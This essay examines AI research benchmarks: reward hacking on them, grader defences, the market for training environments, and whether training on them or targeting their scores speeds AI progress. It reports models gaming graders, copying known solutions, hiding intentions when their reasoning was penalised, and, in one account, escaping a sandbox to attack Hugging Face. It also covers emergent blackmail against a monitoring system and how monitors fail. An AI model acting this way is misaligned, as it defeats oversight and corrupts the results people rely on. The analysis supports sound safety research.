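In 2025 METR reported that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the scoring of RE-Bench tasks instead of doing the intended work. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an account of an independent replication attempt, picks out the task of speeding up a fine-tuning script as the easiest to exploit. METR also tried asking the model to behave. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results:

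| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the code | 70% |

All the figures are multiples of five, which suggests small samples, so the differences between instructions may be due to chance. But no instruction came close to stopping the cheating. According to Rogero, METR found in early 2026 that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, still tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

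PaperBench's rate appears much lower. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs, or 1.5%, but they counted only one kind of cheating. Their monitor searched the agents' logs for the addresses of forbidden pages, and people reviewed the matches. This method would have missed a copy of the forbidden code at an unlisted address. Even a 1.5% rate could matter in training. With 80 attempts per training step, an agent would copy about once per step, and if copying raised its reward, training would make copying more common.

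*Frontis-MA1* reports cheating during training. On difficult tasks, the reward quickly levelled off at a very low value, particularly with the smaller models used in early experiments. In individual attempts, some models randomly shuffled the sample submission and handed it in. A shuffled file has the right format, so it presumably scored slightly better than a crash.

The researchers responded by having another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, check each program before it ran. If o3-mini detects cheating, the program is not run and receives a reward of −0.5. Valid entries receive between 0 and 1, so even a poor honest entry scores higher than detected cheating. Rejecting a program also saves the time it would have taken to run. The check is limited because o3-mini has only the code to go on, not what the program does when it runs.

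### What each defence stops

| Defence | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate execution, where the grader uses a clean machine or its own copy of the code | Typed-in results and altered scoring code | Exploiting a bad metric |
| Isolated answers | Reading the answer file | Finding answers in other files or online |
| Hidden rubric | Writing to a known list of criteria | Learning the criteria from the rewards |
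| Plagiarism check | Copying from known sources | Copying from unlisted sources, or disguised copying |
| Judge that reads the whole attempt | Tricks visible in the code or the record of the work | Tricks that the judge mistakes for good work |

Running the grading separately from the agent's environment has worked well so far. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score on OWE-Bench, because the grader used its own clean copies of the source code and the checking code. PaperBench reruns each submission on a fresh machine for a similar reason.

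This only works if the agent can't break out of its own machine. Rogero recounts how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months in 2026 and eventually gained administrator control. OpenAI discovered this in July, patched the holes and continued training. Days later the models found another way to use the same system. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

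A secure machine does not help if the metric is wrong. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) audits the graders of ResearchGym and another research suite, AutoLab, and lists a way to exploit each task. One metric, for instance, can give a good score to a model that has learned nothing. An agent could exploit this without opening a forbidden file or changing the grader. The only remedy is a better metric, and whoever runs the training has to notice the problem first.

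Agents tend to turn to other sources when particular ones are blocked. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain ways of reaching GitHub, where developers share code, agents tried other commands. Cursor, which makes coding tools, used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts.

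Judges can catch much of this cheating if they see enough of the attempt. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming tasks, an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and extra hidden tests added very little. But *EvilGenie* used its judge only to measure cheating. If a developer also bases the reward on the judge's verdict, training favours any cheating that the judge misses. Rogero cites a 2025 experiment in which penalising models for what they wrote in their reasoning led them to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

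### Is a judge a moving target?

Falck and colleagues suggest that training with judges like theirs may weaken the incentive to cheat. A developer who writes an automatic grader must decide in advance exactly what it will check, which gives the model a fixed target to manipulate. Their judge reviews a finished attempt, including the code and the record of the work, which they call "a moving target". They also observed Faraday completing tasks as intended where other agents produced figures for show, but they say it remains to be seen whether the approach reduces cheating at scale.

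In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. One AI judge supplied the reward, and three stronger judges checked its decisions. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. When the training judge was weak, the share of these that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. This happened even though the model did not see the rubric during training.

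A stronger training judge kept the share between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. This was a large improvement, but the rubric still caused problems. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of changing the grading criteria during training. It ignored a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model could not rely on any one criterion. When a model was trained on the full rubric, the training judge's score on science questions kept rising, but a stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by the end of training. With about half the criteria ignored at each step, the stronger judge's score still fell, but by 16.4 points.

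Faraday's grading target arguably changes less than this one. The judge model and the five parts of the score stay the same, and each task keeps its rubric. Only the work being judged changes, as with any grader. The main advantage of Faraday's judge is that it can inspect the files and rerun the code, while the judges in these two studies only read an answer. That should make many tricks fail, but the model still earns its reward by satisfying the judge.

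Scoring each attempt three times doesn't solve the problem either, because it leaves the judge's bias in place. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as training that increases this bias instead of true quality.

Judging whole attempts looks like a good way to catch cheating, but there is little evidence so far that it removes the incentive to cheat. The evidence from Faraday is weak because the examples of its good conduct are not typical, and it only matched Claude on the part of the score that covers scientific integrity. A better test would be to have people or a different judge look for shortcuts in attempts from successive stages of training. If they found more and more cheating while the training judge's scores kept rising, then judging whole attempts had not removed the incentive.

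### Less skill, and worse habits

A model that earns its rewards by cheating gets less practice at research. In Frontis-MA1's early runs, the reward stopped improving once models learned to shuffle the sample file. In the science experiment by Yang, Guo and colleagues, the model gave worse answers at the end of training than partway through. Agents may therefore learn much less from a released suite with weak graders than its number of tasks suggests, which would also limit how much the suite can speed up AI progress.

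However, developers can repair a grader once they notice the problem. The *Maco-RL* team removed the leaks it found and protected the test files. On another set of tasks, where a lenient AI grader had contributed to repeated collapses in the reward, the team tightened the checks and shortened the attempts, and training then stayed stable for the next 100 steps. A weak grader is therefore more likely to delay developers than to stop them if they read the attempts, but they might never notice the problem if they look only at the rising reward.

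The other danger is that a model learns to cheat in general. Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the basic effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct programs would fail, and gave the model hints about ways to cheat. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. These models then behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as when they could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models trained on a version of the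 problems with the loopholes closed did not get worse, so the cause was the cheating rather than reinforcement learning itself.

When the training instructions in this experiment said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but its behaviour elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. One explanation is that the model was following instructions rather than learning to defy them. This technique, called inoculation prompting, isn't reliable yet, and Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit. They also tried training the model beforehand on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The model came to describe cheating more favourably, but after it learned to cheat, it behaved even worse than models without this earlier training.

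These experiments used programming problems, and Jose and Stastny deliberately made cheating easy in theirs. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a machine learning research suite, but the carry-over is plausible there too, since research tasks also involve writing code for an automatic grader. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes other work in which models trained on examples of low-stakes cheating later cheated in new ways in new environments.

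If the same thing happens with research agents, the consequences could be worse than a wasted training run. Developers would use these agents to run experiments and report the results, including tests of whether the next model is safe. An agent that had learned to satisfy graders without doing the work might report that a safety method succeeded when it had not, and the error could be hard for people relying on the report to spot.

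## What does a public suite add for developers who build private environments?

Developers can avoid some of these grading failures by commissioning their own tasks and testing the graders before training starts. Many already do this, using their own staff or specialist companies. A public suite speeds up their work only if it gives them something they would otherwise lack or get later.

### The private market

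Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a training task usually costs $200 to $2,000. One founder of an environment company said $20,000 was possible but rare, and that figure came up for especially complex software engineering tasks. The simulated software an agent works in can cost much more. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee said a good copy of a product like the messaging system Slack costs about $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

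Exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Part of the premium presumably compensates the seller for giving up other customers, but buyers evidently also value having tasks their competitors lack. A public suite can't give a developer that advantage, because every competitor can download it.

The best-known spending figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The report doesn't show that Anthropic spent the money. Computing costs far more. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, $1 billion would be less than 6% of a year's computing and infrastructure spending.

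Newer figures mostly cover training data of every kind. Mercor, which hires experts to write and grade tasks, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of another report by The Information. In July, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, which designs environments. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion. Smaller sellers are growing too. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reports that investors in Bespoke Labs, which builds environments, included insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. None of these sources gives a figure for AI research tasks.

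In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies that had started selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen such companies, and that OpenAI buys from fewer but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, they write, individual research teams do the buying and have been particularly interested in environments related to machine learning. This is the clearest sign in their account that a leading developer buys AI research tasks from outside. Much of the account is their own belief, without supporting documents.

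Developers also have good reason to build AI research environments themselves. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that working in-house avoids sellers' margins, keeps training priorities secret, and uses expertise the developer already has, for instance in AI research. An AI company may need outside doctors to build a hospital task, but it already employs people who speed up training programs and investigate failed experiments.

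An AI company's records of changes to its own code could also supply tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public software benchmark, turns old code changes into tasks. The pipeline restores the code to its state before a change and asks the agent to make that change. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails on the old code, all the failing tests pass on the new code, and nothing that worked before stops working. About 450,000 changes produced 21,336 tasks, a yield of 4.7%. At that yield, an AI company with 20,000 suitable changes in its training code would get about 950 tasks, more than twelve times as many as MLE-bench contains. The real yield would probably be lower, because changes meant to improve a model are harder to convert than bug fixes. The grader has to run an experiment instead of a quick test.

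Developers publish very little about the private research tasks they train on. They mainly disclose measurements, such as OpenAI's results on shortened versions of MLE-bench and PaperBench. Developers that can afford private suites evidently still find public ones useful as tests, which gives them a reason to keep the public tasks they test on out of training.

### What would it cost to replace a public suite?

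One way to estimate what a release adds is to ask what a developer would have paid for the same number of tasks:

| Suite | Tasks | At $200 each | At $2,000 each | At $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 | $1,400 | $14,000 | $140,000 |
| PaperBench | 20 | $4,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| MLE-bench | 75 | $15,000 | $150,000 | $1.5 million |

Replacing all of MLE-bench would take 0.15% of a $1 billion budget at $20,000 per task, which is a rare price, and at most 0.015% at the usual prices. If the usual prices are for non-exclusive tasks, an exclusive set of the same size would cost up to $750,000, based on a non-exclusive price of $2,000 per task. That is still less than 0.1% of the budget.

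These prices mostly come from software and office work, so they could be badly wrong for research tasks. They are clearly too low for PaperBench. Starace and colleagues valued an expert's time at $100 an hour ($1,200 for 12 hours). At that rate, 20 rubrics cost $100,000 if each takes 50 hours, and $240,000 if each takes three 40-hour weeks, which is closer to the several weeks that Starace and colleagues describe. Both totals are far above the $40,000 in the table, and neither includes the cost of choosing the papers and building the software.

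Developers also can't always get an author's help with a rubric by paying for it. Fewer than half of the authors contacted for PaperBench agreed to help. A developer could pay other experts in the field, but they wouldn't know as well which details of an experiment mattered.

Collecting human results is also expensive. Three 48-hour attempts at each of PaperBench's 20 papers would take 2,880 hours of expert time, which would cost $288,000 at $100 an hour. But a developer needs human results mainly to interpret scores, and can train a model on a task that no person has tried.

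For MLE-bench, the table probably overstates the cost, because Kaggle's organisers and entrants had already done much of the work. Repeating the entrants' work would cost $2 million per competition if 1,000 teams each spent 20 hours on it at $100 an hour. But Kaggle's leaderboards were already public before OpenAI released MLE-bench, so developers could have used them without it.

Automatic construction lowers the cost further. At the 78 cents per task that Qiang and colleagues report, 75 tasks would cost about $59, and a collection the size of OpenMLE-Gym about $4,500. At $200 to $2,000 per expert-made task, a collection that size would cost between $1.2 million and $11.5 million. The gap is so wide partly because the 78 cents excludes the engineers' work on the pipeline and the test agent's attempts, and partly because expert-made tasks should be more varied and reliable. Still, developers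 who need ordinary prediction tasks no longer have to pay $200 for each.

A free suite still costs money to use. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public software benchmark, and that 59.4% of 138 tasks in an audit had serious problems. A careful developer would therefore check public tasks before training on them. If checking takes three hours per task at $100 an hour, 75 tasks would cost $22,500 to check, more than the $15,000 it would cost to buy 75 tasks at the lowest price.

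Computing is likely to cost more than either. In a group of 64 attempts at an MLE-bench task, each lasting the full 24 hours, the agent's programs use 1,536 GPU hours. If an hour on the original GPU costs $1 and the developer uses each task in five training runs, computing for the 75 tasks costs $576,000, not counting the cost of running the model. The tasks themselves would cost $150,000 at $2,000 each. Shorter attempts would cost less, but a developer that can afford this kind of training can usually afford the tasks.

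The replacement estimate also leaves out the value of MLE-bench's format. OpenMLE-Gym, which inherited that format, is more than 70 times as large as MLE-bench. If the format saved each later team some weeks of work, the total saving could easily exceed the value of MLE-bench's 75 tasks. However, the format was not hard to invent. Kaggle already gave entrants public data, hid the test answers and scored their entries, and MLAgentBench had packaged machine learning tasks for AI agents before MLE-bench. Other teams would probably have arrived at something similar, though perhaps in several incompatible versions.

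### Who relied on public suites?

The published training studies show direct use of public material:

| Project | What it took from public suites |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 12 MLE-bench tasks, with a separate model for each |
| Tian and Yang | The 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite |
| ML-Agent | Nine tasks from MLE-bench and MLAgentBench |
| Cai and colleagues | 134 competitions from MLE-Dojo |
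| Zhou and colleagues | 60 MLE-bench tasks, as seeds for 848 artificial ones |
| MLExpert | 134 competitions from MLE-Dojo, nearly half its Kaggle tasks |
| Frontis-MA1 | Mainly the format, plus a few tasks from existing benchmarks |
| K2-Horizon | The MLE-bench format, for its own conversions |
| Falck and colleagues | No tasks: they built theirs from published papers |

The first five projects took all their training tasks, or the seeds for them, from public suites. Without the suites, these researchers would have had to convert Kaggle competitions themselves, as the teams behind MLExpert and Frontis-MA1 later did. That would have delayed the work and might have stopped some of it, particularly in 2025, when automatic conversion was less developed. The table can't show which projects would have gone ahead anyway.

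Academics and small projects that release their models' weights for anyone to use have probably benefited most from public tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, the 134 competitions that Cai and colleagues used would have cost between $26,800 and $268,000. A leading developer could easily afford that, but a university group might not. Public tasks also let these groups compare their methods. However, the computing these tasks require limits the benefit. Cai and colleagues' main run took two days on 96 GPUs, which many academics don't have.

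*Trailing developers* are companies that train large models but are behind the leaders. Some still have large budgets. The six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That total includes some environments, but there is no separate figure for them. The average is about $83 million per developer, so 75 tasks at $2,000 each would take less than 0.2% of what a developer spends with these companies in a year.

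The size of the Chinese market is uncertain. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's total budget for core high-end data at between just over 1 billion and 2 billion yuan (roughly $150 million to $300 million). That conflicts with the Forbes figure unless the two cover different kinds of data or different suppliers. Either amount would easily pay for a few hundred research tasks.

American sellers are also competing for these customers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, one of the largest data companies, sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to environments greatly improved Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year to win clients, including Chinese developers. The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI have criticised Mercor's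 sales to Chinese clients, though they compete with Mercor and so have an obvious interest in criticising it. Mercor's head denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

Apart from price, public tasks may suit trailing developers better because weaker models can still learn from them. The strongest agents now perform so predictably on MLE-bench that they would learn little from being rewarded for medals, but a weaker model still gets mixed results on many of the competitions.

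A public suite also helps trailing developers train their models to imitate stronger ones. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. They can run a stronger model on the suite's tasks and fine-tune their own model on its attempts, though the stronger model's owner may forbid this.

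*Leading developers* probably gain the least from the tasks themselves. They have money, staff who know AI research, and private code they can use to make more realistic tasks. The published training studies offer little direct evidence about these developers, since the studies mostly trained open models with 3 to 36 billion parameters. Leading developers can still learn from results on public tasks. If an academic group finds that rewarding single steps works better than rewarding whole attempts, a leading developer can apply the method to its private tasks. This indirect benefit could be worth more than the 75 tasks, and the replacement-cost estimate does not include it.

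### How benchmarks spread through hubs and sellers

A benchmark is easier to train on once someone has converted it to a common software format. The first user has to connect the tasks, workspace and grader to the training software, but later users can download the finished package. Prime Intellect runs an open Environments Hub for these packages and has paid bounties for environments, including ones based on prominent benchmarks and on nanoGPT speedruns.

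Dataconomy reports that Prime Intellect is aiming the hub at smaller developers and also sells them the computing they need to run the environments. Each free environment could therefore lead developers to buy computing from the company, which gives it an incentive to convert public benchmarks even if nobody pays for the tasks. Most other sellers keep their environments private, according to Kourabi and Patel.

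Public benchmarks can also create demand for private training material. Huxiu describes Chinese data companies that create leaderboards and then sell developers "sprint packs" of practice material from the same source as the test. Some also reword test questions so that a model can practise on them without an obvious match. A developer may buy this material because of the public benchmark without ever training on the released tasks.

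Reputable sellers also benefit from public benchmarks. Foody describes a common industry strategy of building public evaluations, training a cheaper model and then training models for customers. This is a seller's account of its own market, but the incentive is plausible because sellers can use a public test to advertise their expertise and show buyers what their models can't yet do. A researcher at a smaller developer told Barber and Denain that the best task builders are probably the people who create benchmarks that others use.

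The practice packs may not teach much. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several subcontractors until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The first 5% of the data was carefully labelled and the rest was padding. A model trained on such material could improve on the test the material imitates but on little else.

### Are environments the bottleneck?

The value of extra tasks depends on what limits developers. If they have plenty of compute but too few good tasks, a public release could help considerably. Barber and Denain call creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck, because without varied, high-quality tasks a developer risks wasting much of its compute. One founder told them that revenue was limited only by how fast the company could make tasks of the required quality. Managing the task writers and checking their work was harder than finding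 experts.

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate how much a good task is worth. They founded Mechanize, which sells training tasks, so they have a financial interest in the answer. They assume one attempt will use 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, which costs $7.50, so a group of 64 attempts costs $480. A developer that uses the task five times spends $2,400 on compute for it.

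Erdil and colleagues conclude that buying a $100 task to save money makes little sense, because a poor task wastes computing that costs far more. In August 2025 they predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The argument is reasonable in principle, but it values computing at $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4. A developer's own cost is lower unless it could have sold all that computing instead. The right amount to spend also depends on how much an expensive task improves the model, which the calculation doesn't measure.

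*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the next improvement in training environments is more likely to continue the trend in AI progress than to cause a sudden jump, because steady progress already depends on a series of such improvements. Better environments, it says, had probably driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. This was a response to the view that developers had so far trained on poor tasks and would improve rapidly once they got good ones.

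One objection is that developers had only recently begun to take environments seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. Redwood answered that any extra effort spent on environments must be taken from other work, which was probably almost as useful. It accepted that progress would speed up if environments were a much better use of effort than everything else, but saw little public evidence for this.

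Redwood does expect environments to matter. It considers a $1 billion budget for environments plausible for a large developer. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. Redwood estimates that the computing to train on an environment costs $10 to $1,000, and thinks developers could reasonably spend about as much on the environment itself. Erdil and colleagues' figure of $480 per training run falls within that range.

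The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Environments can be a bottleneck, meaning progress would slow if they stopped improving, even if improving them doesn't cause a jump in progress. On either view, a few dozen public tasks add very little to a private supply of 100,000 or more. AI research itself may be an exception. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected growth mainly in coding and office work, so good research tasks may be scarce even in a large private collection. A public suite could then fill a gap, though less so at a developer whose own researchers can write such tasks.

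Redwood's argument is weakest where AI systems build the environments. In 2025 it thought AIs would struggle to make high-quality environments mostly by themselves, and guessed they might need about three more years to manage it. Language models have since built thousands of Kaggle-style tasks for OpenMLE-Gym with little human help. Most are simple prediction problems, which fits Redwood's expectation that AIs would help to make mediocre environments before they could make excellent ones. Redwood also accepts that progress could accelerate if models build the tasks that train their successors, but expects the effect to grow gradually. If this cycle does take hold, public suites will keep getting easier to replace and less valuable to release.

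### What data would settle it?

A developer could measure the effect of public tasks by training three copies of the same model with the same amount of computing. The first copy would train only on private tasks. The second would train on private tasks plus tasks from a public suite or built on its format, and the third on private tasks plus an equal number of newly commissioned research tasks. The developer would then test all three on real research work that resembles none of the training tasks.

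If the second copy did no better than the first, the public suite added nothing to the private environments. If the second and third improved by the same amount, research tasks were useful, but the public ones were replaceable and their release saved only money and time. If the second did best, the public suite contained something the developer couldn't easily buy.

Developers already run similar experiments. Huxiu reports that Chinese buyers test each supplier's data by comparing models trained with and without it, and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help. Developers could run the same comparison on tasks derived from MLE-bench with few changes to the method, but the results would be commercially valuable, so they have little reason to publish them.

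If a developer trained on a public suite in January and would otherwise have had an equally good private one in April, the public suite's release brought that training forward by three months. It brought AI progress as a whole forward by less, because the developer could have worked on something else in the meantime. Internal records could help estimate the time saved by showing when a developer first commissioned research tasks, how long the tasks took to build, and whether the instructions to suppliers named a public benchmark.

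Purchase records would show whether developers bought fewer or more research tasks after a public release. Developers would buy fewer if the public tasks were a substitute for purchased ones, but the market in sprint packs suggests they would buy more. Download counts from public hubs are easier to get but less informative, since a developer may download an environment only to evaluate its model, not to train it. The counts would be much more useful if hubs also recorded how many training runs used each environment and what kind of organisation ran them.

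## Is use for training a larger acceleration risk than use as a score target?

Training on the tasks in MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench is probably not a larger acceleration risk than using their scores as targets. A developer can build substitutes for a few dozen tasks fairly easily, but it has no substitute for a public score that its competitors also report. MLE-bench's format may be an exception, because other teams have used it to build thousands of training tasks. Nobody has measured how much either use speeds up AI progress, so the comparison depends on how each use works and on indirect evidence.

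### How the two routes work

A score target speeds up research by changing what people work on. A low score can show researchers what agents do badly. On PaperBench, agents kept stopping early, so Starace and colleagues wrote a scaffold that prevented this and raised o1's score. A shared test also lets developers compare methods. Cai and colleagues used medal rate on MLE-bench Lite to compare five ways of training their model, without training on any of its competitions, and other teams can now adopt the best one.

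Competition adds to this. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues (not the team that built MLE-bench) expect companies with strong results on AI research tests to publish them for marketing and recruiting. Each published result gives rivals a number to beat and may attract money. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, who helped start the team that became METR, considered the effects of sharing information about AI capabilities, including tasks and test results. He concluded that most of the acceleration comes from extra interest and investment, and a smaller part from better research.

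Training on a benchmark changes the model directly, so nobody has to work out why one attempt beat another, though engineers still have to build the environment and repair its grader. Training also uses results at a scale that people can't match. Cai and colleagues' main run executed and scored 25,600 programs in two days, while a team that tests a new agent once a week gets 52 benchmark results a year.

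AI systems can supply the tasks too. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that an employee of a leading AI company told a 2025 workshop he had used internal AI tools to generate about 1,000 reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made by himself. A model trained in those environments could help generate more of them.

### Comparing the effects

| | Score target | Training use |
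|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months, while people find and test better methods | Days or weeks per training run, once someone has built the environment |
| Size | Unmeasured, but one good method can improve many models | Large gains on similar tasks, unmeasured on real research |
| Who is affected | Anyone who competes on the score, and possibly investors | Mainly academics and trailing developers |
| Replacement | Hard, because a shared test is only useful if others use it | Easy for a few dozen tasks |
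| Duration | Until the top scores bunch together, though the methods last | Until the model nearly always succeeds, and each new model needs the training again |

A large effect matters little if a replacement would have arrived soon. A rough formula is

days of progress gained = days until a replacement × slowdown without the suite

Suppose that without MLE-bench's tasks to train on, a developer would have progressed 2% more slowly for the 90 days it needed to make its own. The release then brought its progress forward by 1.8 days. Suppose also that without a public score to target, it would have progressed only 1% more slowly, but for a year, because no other shared test would have become widely used sooner. The score then brought its progress forward by about 3.7 days. These percentages are invented, but they show why training use accelerates progress less when developers can replace the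 tasks quickly.

Leading developers also want a high public score more than they need the tasks, but they may want one less in AI research than in other subjects. OpenAI reports MLE-bench and PaperBench results under a risk category in which a high score can oblige a company to take precautions, so a company might not want one.

Both effects fade as agents improve, because once scores hardly vary, they don't show which method is better and give a model little to learn from. Developers can keep a training environment useful for longer by making the tasks harder.

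Reinforcement learning in general may also stop delivering such fast gains. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, considers the length of tasks that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled human. This length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The forecast predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing, presumably because a developer can multiply a small budget quickly but can't expand a large one any faster than its total computing. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

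### How the three suites differ

Training use matters most for MLE-bench. Developers could easily replace its 75 competitions, but OpenMLE-Gym has thousands of tasks in much the same format, and training on them substantially raised Frontis-MA1's medal rate. If MLE-bench led to such collections even a few months sooner, that effect could outweigh its role as a score target. It is unclear whether it did, because Kaggle and MLAgentBench already offered most of the same ideas. Even projects that copied its format, such as Frontis-MA1, tested on its competitions, so they were partly working towards a higher MLE-bench medal rate.

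RE-Bench has only seven tasks, and the large training collections copy Kaggle competitions rather than its tasks. RE-Bench may still be more relevant to AI progress than MLE-bench as a score target, because its tasks are closer to work at an AI company and METR compared agents with human experts on them. Search is the main way to use its tasks directly, but a developer that wants faster training code would gain more by running the search on its own code.

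PaperBench has served almost entirely as a score target, at least in published work. Its rubrics may have influenced later training projects such as Faraday, but probably not by much, because Falck and colleagues built their own tasks for Faraday, and Goel and colleagues were already using rubrics as rewards in 2025.

### Three answers to the question

One argument that training is the greater risk is that reinforcement learning has already driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of AI capabilities, apparently because of reasoning models, which are improving two to three times as fast as other models. Developers rely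 heavily on reinforcement learning to make these models. Releasing automatically graded research tasks lets developers apply the same method to AI research, the skill most likely to speed up further AI development.

This is a good reason to worry about training on AI research tasks in general, but a weaker one to worry about three public suites, because leading developers can draw on thousands of private environments. The argument also applies less to research that software can't grade. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

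Use as a score target could be the larger risk because it reaches even the developers who least need the tasks. A single score can influence every company, university group and investor that follows it. When someone publishes a better method, others can use it on larger models and private tasks. Training on a public task improves only one model at a time.

Companies already have strong reasons to automate AI research. Toner and colleagues, for example, cite OpenAI's goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A medal rate is unlikely to change such ambitious plans, although it could affect which methods the companies' researchers try.

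Others might answer that the two uses can't be separated, because a prominent score creates demand for training environments that resemble the benchmark. Training in those environments then raises scores, which keeps the benchmark prominent. China's market in practice packs suggests that this demand exists, but most of the packs are for other kinds of benchmark, so it is unknown how large the effect is for AI research suites.

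If this view is right, the definition used so far counts some progress twice. It credits each route with whatever progress would disappear without it. Suppose a release has these effects, again with invented numbers:

| What developers can use the suite for | Progress brought forward |
|---|---|
| Neither route | 0 days |
| Score target only | 2 days |
| Training only | 3 days |
| Both | 10 days |

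The release brought progress forward by 10 days. Ending training use would lose 8 of those days, and ending use as a score target would lose 7. The losses add up to more than 10 because 5 of the days depend on both routes. It then matters little which route is larger, since stopping either would remove most of the effect.

The two uses could also substitute for each other. If together they brought progress forward by 10 days, but the score target alone would have done so by 7 and training alone by 8, then ending training use would reduce the speedup by only 3 days, and ending use as a score target would reduce it by only 2.

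### Should anyone publish capability benchmarks?

Some critics in the AI safety community argue that benchmarks have been the main tool researchers use to improve capabilities for more than a decade. On this view, publishing a hard and meaningful test may advance AI more than publishing an agent that does well on it, because the test guides everyone's work. They also doubt that a benchmark result will make companies or governments slow down. Although someone else may well build the test anyway, the critics would prefer safety researchers to work on other things.

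Christiano gives the fullest defence of sharing information about AI capabilities. He argues that companies take too few precautions when they underestimate their own systems, and that governments respond mainly to what AI can do. He also argues that people outside the field learn the most from published results, while those pushing AI forward already have a good sense of what it can and can't do. Progress depends on many things besides information about capabilities, including hardware, talent and money, so he thinks such information can account for only part of it. His guess, which he calls wild, is that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

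That estimate covers acceleration from people investing more because they had underestimated AI, and from researchers making better progress because they understand its limits. Both are effects of using a benchmark as a score target. Christiano includes tasks among the things worth sharing but doesn't count the possibility that developers will train on them. If the benefits are five to ten times the harm from use as a score target, publication would do more harm than good only if training use did more than four to nine times as much harm as use as a score target. That seems unlikely for RE-Bench and PaperBench. It is conceivable for MLE-bench's format, but only if similar formats would have taken much longer to appear without it.

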